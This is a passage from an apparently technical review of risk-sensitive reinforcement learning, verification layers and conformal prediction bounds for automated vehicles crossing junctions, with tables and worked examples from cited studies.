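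Each table cell gives the share of runs that ended in a violation, the share that got stuck, and the average speed. For 2025, violations are collisions only, and a run counts as stuck after 20 seconds. For 2026, violations also include breaches of traffic rules.

| Version | 2025, three manoeuvres | 2026, random destinations | 2026, dense left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.5%, 1.2%, 7.8 m/s | 10.1%, 0.1%, 7.8 m/s | 15.5%, 1.2%, 7.5 m/s |
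| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 2.8%, 27.8%, 6.8 m/s | 4.6%, 86.2%, 3.8 m/s | 3.4%, 88.1%, 3.2 m/s |
| Filter adjusted by uncertainty | 3.7%, 4.7%, 7.8 m/s | 4.5%, 3.2%, 7.3 m/s | 7.9%, 5.8%, 6.7 m/s |

The adjusted filter cut violations by about half or more compared with no filter. Neither study reports crossing times, so the delays given here are estimated from average speeds. The delay was negligible in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, the same distance took about 7% longer in ordinary traffic and 12% longer in dense traffic.

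Measuring uncertainty is less clearly the cause of the gain over the unadjusted filter. The 2026 formula makes δ positive whenever σ is below its 95th percentile, so the constraint is looser than the standard one about 95% of the time. The standard filter was so strict that the car hardly moved, so almost any loosening would have helped. Testing a filter with a constant positive slack would have shown how much the uncertainty estimate added, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

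The slack also weakens the guarantee. At 5 m, where h = 0, a slack of 1 allows the car to move closer. If the slack stays at 1, the constraint eventually permits a separation of 3.9 m. The car may still avoid a collision because D includes a buffer, but a confident policy reduces that buffer. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the car may be physically unable to carry out the action the constraint requires, and that the filter looks only one step ahead.

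An action can also have low measured uncertainty and high risk. The 2026 system measures the spread of returns only within the worst quarter of outcomes. If an action has a 30% chance of a crash and all crashes give about the same return, the worst quarter is all crashes and has almost no spread. If the critics also give similar estimates, σ is close to zero and the constraint loosens. The policy should rarely propose such an action, but the filter is meant for the cases when it does.

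### Preparing for the worst preference

Zhang and colleagues object to setting α by hand. Training usually keeps α constant throughout each episode, so the policy never practises changing its caution mid-manoeuvre, as an adaptive system must. CVaR also ignores every outcome outside the worst fraction, and a rule that sets α from a sensor reading works only if the reading reflects the danger. *DiffCVaR* (2026) likewise argues that hand-written rules are hard to tune when obstacles behave in several different ways, and proposes learning the adjustment inside a safety filter.

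Zhang and colleagues' method starts with the training on random quantile weights described earlier. After training, the software scores each action by its worst average return over all weightings close to equal:

minimize Σ wₖZₖ subject to Σ wₖ log(K wₖ) ≤ ρ,

where the Zₖ are the K quantiles and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The radius ρ limits how far the weights may depart from equality. With ρ = 0 the score is the ordinary average.

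Going at the van has a 10% chance of −1. The radius used for the boats, ρ = 0.005, raises the weight of that failure from 10% to about 13% and lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.65, the same as CVaR at α = 0.76. If failure had a probability of 1%, the same radius would roughly double its weight, as CVaR does at α = 0.47. With a fixed radius, the method is therefore relatively more cautious about rare failures, which CVaR with a single α cannot be.

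But someone still has to choose ρ. Zhang and colleagues picked it on separate validation scenes and then kept it fixed, with a value 50 times larger for the boats than for the drones. The drones' radius of 0.0001 corresponds to α = 0.96 in the van example, which is almost the same as ignoring risk. It therefore made little difference in the drone tests, where the same trained network succeeded 84.3% of the time with worst-case scoring and 84.0% with the ordinary average. In the hardest boat task, the figures were 86.7% and 82.7%, a difference of six runs in 150. Most of the improvement over an ordinary IQN came from the varied training.

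The varied training also did not make a low α safe. At α = 0.25, the network succeeded in only 9% of the easiest boat tests.

### May the passenger choose?

Letting the passenger choose the risk level is technically possible. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) gives the policy its risk level as an input and trains it across many levels, so a mobile robot's user can change the level without retraining. Training across the range matters, and Hoel and colleagues warn against simply lowering α after risk-neutral training.

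Car makers already sell something that looks similar. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human must supervise, offers speed profiles from relaxed to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, said it was seeking information from Tesla about Mad Max, and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible. An earlier Tesla option broke traffic rules by letting cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no traffic or pedestrians nearby. Even with that check and the driver's consent, the rule-breaking was not acceptable, and Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 to remove the option after discussions with the regulator.

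A profile of this kind sets a driving style but does not tell the driver how likely a crash or a hard stop is. A calibrated risk level would come with a rate, such as one emergency manoeuvre per hundred crossings, and tests on the relevant roads would have to confirm that rate. α has an exact definition but is no better calibrated, as Tang and colleagues showed when they moved to another simulator. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) audits distributional methods and examines whether the learned distributions deserve any trust.

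One argument for letting passengers choose is that human drivers already decide how briskly to drive. Someone who gets carsick and someone late for a train reasonably want different rides, and passengers who find the car too slow may turn off the self-driving system and drive themselves. The objection is that the passenger saves time while others, such as the driver in the crossing lane, share the danger without having agreed to it or gaining anything from it. If failure means a crash, raising α from 0.1 to 1 in the earlier example makes the car accept ten times the risk.

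A fixed verification layer removes much of the conflict between the passenger's preferences and other people's safety, because it overrides actions that fail its checks. The passenger is then well placed to choose the risk level, since the choice is largely between a faster trip and fewer jolts from overrides. Some of the risk still falls on others. Each hard stop endangers the car behind, and a bolder car spends more time near the layer's limits, where it has less room if another driver is speeding or a motorcycle goes undetected. Engineers should therefore limit the passenger's choice to settings that have all passed the same safety tests.

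The layer also has to stay the same at every setting. In Li and colleagues' system it would change with α, because the software calculates σ from the worst fraction of outcomes that α selects. A passenger who changed α would also change how closely the car may approach everyone else.

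## Can the learned return distributions be trusted to measure risk?

No choice of α can make the car careful about failures missing from the learned return distribution. If the distribution includes failures that never happen, a low α also makes the car wait unnecessarily.

### Restarting from the same moment

Researchers can check learned return distributions in video games by restarting a saved game from the same moment thousands of times and comparing the outcomes with the agent's predictions. Hari Prasad's July 2026 audit, *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested 33 agents this way. The agents had learned small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN.

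The audit concentrates on predicted trade-offs, where neither of the agent's two best actions looks better at every quantile. Only there can α change which of the two looks better. If θᵢ(a) is the i-th of N learned quantiles for action a, the size of the trade-off is

excess = (1/N) Σ |θᵢ(a₁) − θᵢ(a₂)| − |mean(a₁) − mean(a₂)|.

In the earlier example, going returned 0.9 nine times in ten and −1 the other time, while waiting always returned 0.6. With ten quantiles, the average distance between the two return distributions is (1.6 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.43. The means differ by 0.11, so the excess is 0.32. If going were better at every quantile, the excess would be zero.

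For each agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by predicted excess and picked 49 from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Prasad then ran the game 2,000 times from each state with each of the two actions, letting the agent play on as usual afterwards. A predicted excess counted as refuted if it was larger than the real outcomes allowed at 95% confidence. A trade-off counted as confirmed if the excess between the real outcomes of the two actions was larger than the excess between two halves of one action's outcomes, which differ only by chance.

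Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results, and anyone who repeats it in a driving simulator could make the same mistakes. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every run from a given state had the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. The other used only 200 runs per action and a fixed threshold. At that sample size, two samples from the same distribution can show an excess of 0.2, so two-thirds of the trade-offs seemed real when all were noise.

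### Trade-offs that did not exist

The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% that the real outcomes refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The clearest errors were in Breakout states where the agent had already missed the ball. There, all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the network predicted trade-offs of up to 0.44. Longer training did not make the predictions more reliable. For QR-DQN on Breakout, the share of predicted trade-offs that were refuted was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents that differed only in random seed predicted different trade-offs, which suggests that the predictions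 came from the training process rather than the game.

Prasad also reports that the predicted and real trade-offs were uncorrelated, and that shuffling the QR-DQN predictions among states left the refuted share almost unchanged (81% against 79%). These two findings add less than they seem to, because the games contained hardly any trade-offs large enough to detect. The zero confirmations show this, since the confirmation test compares real outcomes only with each other. Even a good detector would show no correlation in such games. The audit is strong evidence that the networks raise false alarms, but it could not test whether they also miss real risks.

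### Acting on the advice

A driver needs to know whether choosing by CVaR leads to safer actions. Prasad took the top-ranked states where one action had a better true CVaR and checked how often the network's CVaR and its average each picked that action. These are the QR-DQN results at α = 0.1. Regret is the true CVaR lost by picking the wrong action.

| Game | States | Safer action picked: CVaR / average | Regret: CVaR / average |
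|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% / 44% | 0.20 / 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% / 63% | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% / 48% | 0.20 / 0.26 |

CVaR helped in Breakout, did worse than a coin toss in Seaquest and made little difference in Asterix. With IQN, CVaR also did better than the average in Breakout (79% against 42%) but worse in Asterix (47% against 73%). With C51, the average did better than CVaR in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether the advice would help.

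The samples are small. In Breakout, 81% is 22 of 27 states, and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 92% even if the states are independent. The Breakout result may also have little to do with weighing risk. Where there is no trade-off, the action with the better CVaR also has the better average, so an agent that compares averages and picks the wrong action has misjudged them. Using the lower quantiles probably corrected some of those mistakes.

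### A game with real gambles

To make sure the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a ten-step corridor with a known answer. At each step, the agent either takes a certain reward of 0.5 or gambles on 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see g for every step. Both choices have the same average reward, so when g is above zero, they differ only in risk.

The audit confirmed 143 of 147 states, and in the other four g was zero. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96 to 100% of the real trade-offs at every size, down to g = 0.05. QR-DQN's predictions here had a correlation of 0.92 with the real trade-offs, and choosing by its CVaR gave the safer action in at least 99% of the states that had one. So a quantile network can learn risk accurately when the risk is real, visible and frequent in training.

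### Repairs that did not work

Prasad tried three fixes on the Atari-like games. One was to train QR-DQN to maximize CVaR at α = 0.25, but 88 to 98% of the top predictions were still refuted. Another was to average an ensemble of five networks, which lowered the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest.

The third repair, recalibration, uses states with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts predicted trade-offs into realistic ones. In the corridor, it removed every refuted prediction and kept at least 98% of the real trade-offs. In the Atari-like games, it shrank the top predictions to 12–22% of their size, and the network no longer predicted any trade-off. That is roughly correct, because these games have almost none, though Prasad takes it as proof that the network holds no usable information about risk. A curve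 fitted to these games would be dangerous to use elsewhere, because it would erase real trade-offs along with false ones.

Learned distributions also exaggerate the spread of returns for simulated walking and running robots. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) trained agents on four such robots, froze each policy and compared the learned distributions with the actual returns. IQN's spread was 1.2 to 11 times the actual spread. Its central 80% interval contained only 5 to 46% of the actual returns, partly because the training method biases the averages. After the researchers aligned the predicted and actual averages, the intervals contained 85 to 100% of the returns, so they were too wide. The rival method that the paper proposes also exaggerated the spread on three of the four robots.

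A learned return distribution can be wrong even when its average is good. In a simple test problem in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), one training objective produced a collapsed distribution whose average was about as good as the averages from objectives that fitted the distribution well. A policy that performs well at α = 1 may therefore have a learned distribution that is useless for measuring its risks.

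### What this means at a junction

A junction has larger real differences in risk than the Atari-like games. The excess of 0.32 in the van example is large for returns between −1 and 0.9. Choosing by CVaR clearly reduced collisions in the simulated junctions of Hoel and colleagues and of Bernhard and colleagues. That would be unlikely if the learned tails were pure noise. Driving resembles the corridor in this respect, but a car has to infer the size of each gamble from a few noisy observations of another driver, while the agent in the corridor could see it.

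False alarms matter in the uneventful situations that make up much of driving. Suppose that crossing an empty junction always returns 0.8 and waiting a little always returns 0.7. The network predicts the return of waiting correctly, but for crossing it predicts 0.82 with probability 0.9 and 0.6 with probability 0.1. The average of this prediction, 0.798, is almost correct, but its CVaR is 0.82 − 0.022/α, which falls below 0.7 when α is less than about 0.18. At those settings the car waits at the empty junction. With a discount factor of 0.99, this mistake delays the car by 13 steps, or 4 seconds.

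There appears to be no published audit of this kind for a driving policy. The closest is *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2024), which tested a network trained to estimate the probability of a collision within the next 2 seconds. The training data came from 2,000 drives in CARLA by a scripted, deliberately aggressive driver and included 744 collisions. On new drives, the estimates were neither too high nor too low on average. The estimate exceeded 20% in 98% of 50 cases in the last 0.4 seconds before a crash, but in only 38% of cases 1.6 to 2 seconds before.

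An unbiased average is a weak test, because a network that assigned the overall collision rate to every scene would also pass. Steinecker and colleagues show that their estimates rise before a crash, but they do not show that scenes rated at 20% lead to a crash one time in five. Their network also evaluates a single fixed driving policy and does not compare actions, which a car must do to choose actions by CVaR.

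An audit like Prasad's should be possible in a junction simulator, where 2,000 restarts would be enough to measure a 2% chance of an override to within about 0.6 percentage points. A one-in-a-million crash would almost never appear in those restarts, so the method can check the part of the tail that determines comfort but not the part that determines deaths. Some networks cannot even represent such rare events. Haußmann and Kandemir found that methods that store a distribution as a set of equally weighted returns needed about 10/p returns to locate a disaster of probability p, which would mean 10 million returns for a one-in-a-million crash.

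### The best choice now and the best whole trip

Even if the distributions were accurate, a separate problem would remain, which *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) illustrates with a two-stage choice. The paper's numbers can also describe a crossing. The ego vehicle sets off, and nine times in ten no other car appears and it scores 2. If another car does appear, the ego vehicle can stop for a certain score of 0 or carry on, which scores 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. With α = 0.1, the two plans compare as follows.

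| If another car appears | Scores over all trips | CVaR before setting off | CVaR after the car appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |

Judged before the trip starts, the better plan is to carry on when another car appears, because the worst tenth of trips then averages (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2)/0.1 = 0.7. But if the car applies α = 0.1 again when the other car appears, it stops, and the CVaR of the whole trip falls to 0. Meeting the other car already puts the trip in the worst tenth, so the second calculation covers only the worst tenth of that tenth, or 1% of all trips.

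This is called time inconsistency, and whether it is a fault depends on what the scores represent. If −2 represents hard braking, the passenger should prefer the plan that is best over the many trips they will take. If it represents a crash, the other driver faces a 10% risk of being hit and gains nothing from the trips on which no other car came. Stopping is then the better choice, even though it lowers the CVaR of the whole trip.

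However, choosing afresh at each step, as IQN does, is not reliably cautious. Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this rule can miss both the best CVaR for the whole trip and the best nested CVaR, which applies CVaR stage by stage. In an experiment in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simple agent of this type produced a noisy policy and got worse returns than a method that directly optimized the CVaR of whole episodes.

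### Ways to make the choices consistent

Nested CVaR replaces the last stage by its CVaR, then takes the CVaR of those values at the stage before, and so on back to the start. The choices are consistent, but the result can be too optimistic in some problems, as Lim and Malik show, and far too cautious in others. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent with α = 0.1 accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a probability of about 0.001 of losing 5. Over a crossing of 30 steps with α = 0.5, nested CVaR would treat a failure that requires bad luck at every step, with a chance of one half each time, as certain, although its real probability is less than one in a billion.

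A second remedy is to remember a target for the whole trip. CVaR can also be written as

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[max(0, s − Z)]/α },

where s is the target and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. In the crossing example the best target is s = 1, and carrying on gives 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7, as before. When the other car appears, the ego vehicle compares shortfalls instead of applying α again. Carrying on has an average shortfall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and stopping has one of 1, so the car keeps to its plan.

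After each step, the software subtracts the reward from s and divides by γ. Kamran's reward is zero until the crossing ends, so until then s would change only with time, and the car would need to track little more than the elapsed time. Lim and Malik built this update into QR-DQN, but it is still unknown whether their training always converges. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives approximate guarantees for a related method.

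The software could instead adjust α during the trip, raising it from 0.1 to 1 when the other car appears. This would suit a run-time setting, because one policy could take the current α as an input. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the usual way of computing such a policy can fail to find the best one. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give a problem in which no single policy of this type is best for every starting α, and they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

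That limit applies to policies that track the risk level but not to those that track a target. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) tracks the return so far on a grid of values and computes policies for all risk levels in a single run. It also spreads the learning signal over the steps of a trip, whereas older methods gave it only at the end. Spreading the signal would not help with Kamran's reward, because there is nothing to spread until the crossing is over.

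### What a wrong distribution costs

Both kinds of error are tolerable when a sound verification layer checks the policy's actions, because the layer does not use the learned distribution and errors in it cannot weaken the check. If the network predicts a failure that never happens, the car waits too long. If it misses a real one, the policy proposes an unsafe action, the layer overrides it and the passengers feel a jolt. Time inconsistency likewise causes only short delays and jolts.

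Without a safety layer, a failure that the network misses can lead to a crash, as it could for Hoel and colleagues' simulated truck. Li and colleagues' system is only partly protected, because its safety filter loosens when the learned returns look certain, even if all the networks have missed the same danger. A safety layer meant to catch a network's mistakes should therefore not get its limits from that network.

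## How can the worst-case assumptions be relaxed, and what does each relaxation cost?

If its assumptions are strict enough, a verification layer never lets the car go. The ego vehicle in the earlier example stands half a metre before a 4 m conflict zone and needs 2.6 seconds to get clear, including the safety margin. In that time a hidden car covers 36 m at 50 km/h, 73 m at 100 km/h and 146 m at 200 km/h. If hidden cars may appear at any speed, no gap is safe, because however far the ego vehicle can see, a fast enough car would still reach the zone too early.

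Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by setting a maximum reasonable speed and blaming the crash on a hidden driver who exceeds it. The speed they assume then determines whether the ego vehicle ever crosses. If a wall hides all but the 30 m of lane nearest the zone, the ego vehicle may cross if hidden cars are assumed never to exceed 41 km/h, but it waits forever if they may drive at 50 km/h.

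The speed assumption matters even more if the ego vehicle also has to be considerate. German law requires a driver who crosses a priority road neither to endanger nor to significantly impede the traffic on it. Naumann's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles*, turns this into two alternative rules. One requires 2.5 seconds between the ego vehicle leaving the zone and the other car arriving. The second requires that the other driver be able to stop before the zone by braking at only 1 m/s² after a one-second reaction time. At a speed of v m/s, stopping this way takes v + v²/2 metres.

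| Assumed speed of the other car | Half-second margin | 2.5-second gap | Room for gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s (32 km/h) | 24 m | 52 m | 50 m |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 37 m | 80 m | 112 m |
| 28 m/s (100 km/h) | 73 m | 160 m | 420 m |

(The first column of distances uses the example above. The other two are Naumann's, and the 2.5-second rule there assumes a 5 m car that accelerates at 1.8 m/s².)

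The safety check still gives a guarantee, though under narrower conditions, if it allows for harder emergency braking, assumes other drivers obey legal limits, or keeps track of what was hidden. A statistical bound replaces the guarantee with a probability. Relying on other drivers to react can leave either a narrower guarantee or only a probability, depending on whether the car waits to see the reaction.

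### Harder emergency manoeuvres

In the earlier worked example with 30 m of visible lane, the layer allowed only gentle braking because emergency braking was limited to 4 m/s². If the limit were 10 m/s², all three actions would pass the stop test, whatever was hidden behind the van. Even after accelerating for a second, the car would need 4.5 m to stop and have 5.25 m available.

Raising the limit on emergency jerk has a similar effect. When Kamran and colleagues raised it for their rule-based driver, the average crossing time fell and the average jerk rose. In the worked example, a limit of 5 m/s³ left the gently braking car 0.51 m short of the zone, and a limit of 10 m/s³ would leave it 0.98 m short. With a limit of 2.5 m/s³, the car would end up 0.34 m inside the zone, so the layer would reject even the gentle braking and the car would have to slow down earlier.

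Allowing the car to swerve can also let it follow its plan for longer. Pek and Althoff tested this with a real BMW and a simulated car that cut in ahead of it and braked. The BMW could wait one planning step longer if it swerved onto the shoulder than if it made an emergency stop. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.1 m/s² in this test and 4.8 m/s² in another, when it swerved around a foam pedestrian.

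Pek and Althoff note that designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as possible, because it then interferes least. Intervening later makes the stop harsher and narrows the guarantee, which now depends on grip that the road may not provide. If the layer is designed for braking at 10 m/s² and a wet road allows only 6, the car that accelerated for a second stops 2.3 m inside the conflict zone. The jerk-limit test could not reveal this problem because the simulated brakes always delivered the assumed deceleration.

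### Lawful or foreseeable behaviour

The assumed top speed is one of many limits on what other road users may do. The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions of this kind. An automated car's safety model has to allow for "reasonably foreseeable" motion by others, such as how hard they brake or accelerate.

Designers still need numerical limits for these assumptions. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, followed the standard's method. They defined driving scenarios, identified which aspects of motion mattered for safety in each, and took the limits from recorded traffic. This bases the assumptions on evidence, but a recording contains only the behaviour that occurred while it ran. If a designer records 999 drivers and uses their highest speed as the limit, the next driver from the same traffic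 has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. The layer still treats the limit as absolute.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers have to refine the standard's list of assumptions, and that the standard does not settle how the assumptions should depend on where the car operates. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no conformity test, does not prescribe how the ego vehicle should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other. For example, one car's safety might depend on others braking at 4 m/s², while another car never brakes harder than 3 m/s².

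Pek and Althoff measured how often their fail-safe planning, which checks plans against all lawful behaviour, would interrupt ordinary driving. They recorded four drives by a human in dense traffic on a 17 km route near Munich, then checked whether the method would have accepted what the driver did. The drive with the most rejections had 101 in 6,157 checks, or 1.64%.

After examining each case, they judged 47 of the rejections justified. The driver was too close to the car ahead in 26 of these, the car's estimate of its surroundings was too uncertain in 18, and a pedestrian stepped into the road in 3. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the software did not account for right-of-way rules and predicted that other cars would turn across the BMW's path. The rest came from errors in the optimization (14) and a gap in the map (7). The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would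 have slowed the car by about 30%.

Programming the right-of-way rules into the software would therefore have removed 33 of the 54 false alarms, leaving 21, or 0.34% of the checks. But the guarantee would no longer cover a driver who turns left without yielding. Most of the route gave the BMW right of way, so these rates probably understate how often the method would stop a car trying to cross a priority road. The check ran only after the drives, so the study could not measure how the traffic behind would have reacted to the extra braking.

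Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision still happens, they can prove that another road user broke the rules. This proof helps a manufacturer or a court more than it helps an injured passenger. Krasowski and colleagues describe such legal safety as a weakened specification because it excludes crashes that others make inevitable. But the opening example shows that it is necessary to assume some limit on others' behavior. Allowing for modest speeding adds little to the sight line that the standing car needs, which grows from 36 m to 40 m if others are assumed to drive at 55 km/h where the limit is 50.

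### Remembering what was hidden

A layer without memory can place a ghost vehicle where no real car could be. In *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, Wang, Burger and Stiller use the ego vehicle's earlier observations to rule out some of these ghosts.

Their method divides every position and speed a hidden car could have into boxes, each spanning 0.2 m of position and 1 m/s of speed. At each step, every box moves and grows as far as the assumed limits on braking (4 m/s²) and acceleration (3 m/s²) permit. The method then deletes each box that reaches a visible part of the road, since the sensors would have seen a car there. The remaining boxes cover every position and speed a hidden car could still have, provided no car reverses or exceeds the speed limit.

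Suppose a parked lorry hides 10 m of a lane with a limit of 13 m/s. If nothing emerges for one second, no hidden car can be driving faster than 11.5 m/s, and after two seconds none can be faster than 8 m/s. The bound then settles at 7.7 m/s, because a car could have been standing at the far end and have only just accelerated. The stationary ego vehicle now needs a sight line of 29 m instead of 34 m. The reduction is small because a slow hidden car can speed up once it emerges.

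The method helps more when the ego vehicle's movement reveals the hidden stretch. Wang and colleagues compared it in two simulated scenes with the memoryless check by Orzechowski and colleagues, who had suggested tracking as an improvement. The method ruled out almost every possible hidden car after about 3.5 seconds in a merge past a fixed obstacle, and after about 2.5 seconds at a junction where a slow-moving vehicle blocked the view. In both scenes, the ego vehicle braked less and drove faster overall than with the memoryless check. In a separate test, 1,000 simulated hidden cars that accelerated and braked at random all stayed within the predicted boxes.

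Two scenes demonstrate the idea but are too few to estimate the average time saved. Wang and colleagues' method also does no better than one without memory when a wall hides one arm of a junction all the way to the edge of the view, because a new car can enter the hidden stretch at full speed at any moment. Excess caution is worst at this kind of junction. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) also lowers the possible speed of hidden cars over time and has the same limitation.

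The new guarantee depends on every earlier observation as well as the current one. If the sensors miss a motorcycle as it rides behind the lorry, the layer may wrongly rule out a vehicle there, whereas a layer without memory would still assume a ghost vehicle. The method in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* also uses the map and the limits of each vehicle type, but it has the same weakness because it relies on past observations.

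Tracking can also make a car more careful than it would be if it ignored hidden traffic. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* simulated a motorcycle emerging from behind a truck. The planner that tracked hidden areas had already stopped and detected the motorcycle 5.2 m away, while the planner without tracking crashed into it. But the tracking planner assumed that hidden vehicles drive at no more than 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. If it had assumed ordinary city speeds, it would have had to stop sooner or wait longer.

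### Counting on others to react

A driver who sees the ego vehicle pull out will normally brake, and a safety layer that assumes this can accept much shorter gaps. Naumann gives an example in which the ego vehicle joins a priority road almost from a standstill while another car approaches at 100 km/h. If the other driver may have to brake at 7 m/s² after a one-second reaction, a gap of 84 m is enough to avoid a crash. If the driver only has to brake gently, at 1 m/s², the gap must be 420 m.

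The shorter gap is safe only if the other driver reacts quickly. If the driver takes two seconds to react instead of one, the other car has only 28 m left to brake. If the ego vehicle has stalled after pulling out, the other car hits it at 71 km/h.

The ego vehicle can avoid this risk by waiting for evidence. For lane changes in dense traffic, Naumann has the car signal, move towards the edge of its lane and check whether the driver behind in the other lane keeps a safe distance. The car changes lanes only if the gap stays large enough for a set time, and otherwise gives up. In simulation, courteous drivers opened a gap, and the car gave up when drivers ignored its signal. Misjudging a driver's courtesy delays the car by a few seconds, but its safety guarantee still holds.

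Kamran and colleagues' layer can't use courtesy in this way. In the earlier example, a driver who had stopped to yield could still reach the conflict zone in 2 seconds, less than the 2.6 seconds the stationary ego vehicle needs. If the layer assumed that a stopped driver takes at least one second to set off, the arrival time would be 3 seconds and the ego vehicle could go. The guarantee would then no longer cover a driver who was already releasing the brake.

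*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) models the ego vehicle and a hidden car as players in a game, which accounts for how the ego vehicle can respond after the other car appears. Many planners instead avoid every place that a hidden car could reach based on the current view, although the ego vehicle will see more as it moves. The game still allows the hidden car to make the worst possible moves, so the method does not rely on other drivers being courteous.

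### A 99% bound in place of an absolute one

Even a driver who obeys the law could end up in a wide range of positions. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² could travel anywhere from 6 m to 26 m in the next two seconds. Most cars will end up near the middle of that range, and conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to calculate a narrower range that should contain most of them.

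Suppose engineers compare 199 of a network's predictions with what the cars then did, sort the errors by size and take the 198th smallest, say 3 m. If the next situation comes from the same traffic as the first 199, the error will be at most 3 m with a probability of at least 99%. The planner therefore keeps the ego vehicle out of a 6 m stretch, 3 m on either side of the predicted position, instead of 20 m. The method needs no model of how drivers think, and the result holds even for a poor network, because larger errors produce a larger margin.

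The 99% guarantee can apply to each prediction or to a whole crossing. If it applies to each prediction, and a crossing involves 30 predictions with independent errors, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If it applies to the whole crossing, a car that crosses ten junctions a day would have about 37 misses a year on average. A miss means the other car left its predicted stretch, but it may still be far from the ego vehicle, so the bound alone can't be used to calculate how many misses end in a crash. To guarantee at most one miss in a million crossings, the engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded crossings for comparison.

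The 99% is also an average over all situations. Suppose one situation in ten is a junction with a blocked view. If the bound fails 10% of the time at those junctions and never fails elsewhere, it still holds 99% of the time overall. At the junction with the parked van, however, it would fail ten times as often as the average suggests. Engineers can calibrate the bound separately for such junctions, but they need enough recordings of them.

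Krasowski and colleagues consider probabilistic methods especially suitable where nobody can put a fixed limit on the errors. This is the case for real sensors, unlike the simulated ones in Kamran's tests. A guarantee that does hold 99% of the time may then be better than a false claim of 100%. Oh and colleagues instead require catastrophic failures to have a probability of exactly zero, so their theorem about perfect filters does not cover a layer that is right 99% of the time.

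### When the traffic changes

Conformal bounds fail if the car meets traffic unlike the traffic in the recordings. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of network that generates new examples, to simulate how other road users might move in the new environment. It then widens the margins to allow for the remaining difference between the generated and the real traffic. This robust version led to fewer safety violations than ordinary conformal planning.

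The extra protection requires assuming a limit on how much the traffic can change, just as worst-case analysis requires assuming a top speed for a hidden car. If at most 0.5% of situations differ from the recordings, a bound calibrated to 99.5% still holds 99% of the time. If 2% can differ in any way, only a margin covering the whole road can guarantee 99%.

The ego vehicle can cause the change itself. If it adopts a larger margin and hesitates, the drivers and pedestrians around it behave differently, and the previously measured prediction errors no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) therefore recalculates the bound in rounds. In each round, the car drives with the current margin, and engineers measure the new prediction errors and use them to set the next margin.

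Whether the margins settle depends on how strongly other road users respond to them. If each new margin is 1 m plus half the old one, a margin that starts at 3 m shrinks to 2.5 m, then 2.25 m, and approaches 2 m. If each new margin is instead 1 m plus 1.2 times the old one, it grows to 4.6 m, then 6.5 m, until the car can no longer find a gap. In the second case, each increase in the margin makes the traffic less predictable, so the car needs a still larger margin. Binny gives conditions under which this process converges.

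*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also updates the policy in rounds. It calculates in advance how far a change in the car's policy can shift the behaviour of others, and widens the safety margin accordingly. This restores a probabilistic guarantee for each episode. Earlier planners that modelled reactions performed better in practice than those that ignored them, but lacked this guarantee. The guarantee depends on the assumed strength of the reactions, which is hard to measure for human drivers, particularly near a car they have not encountered before.

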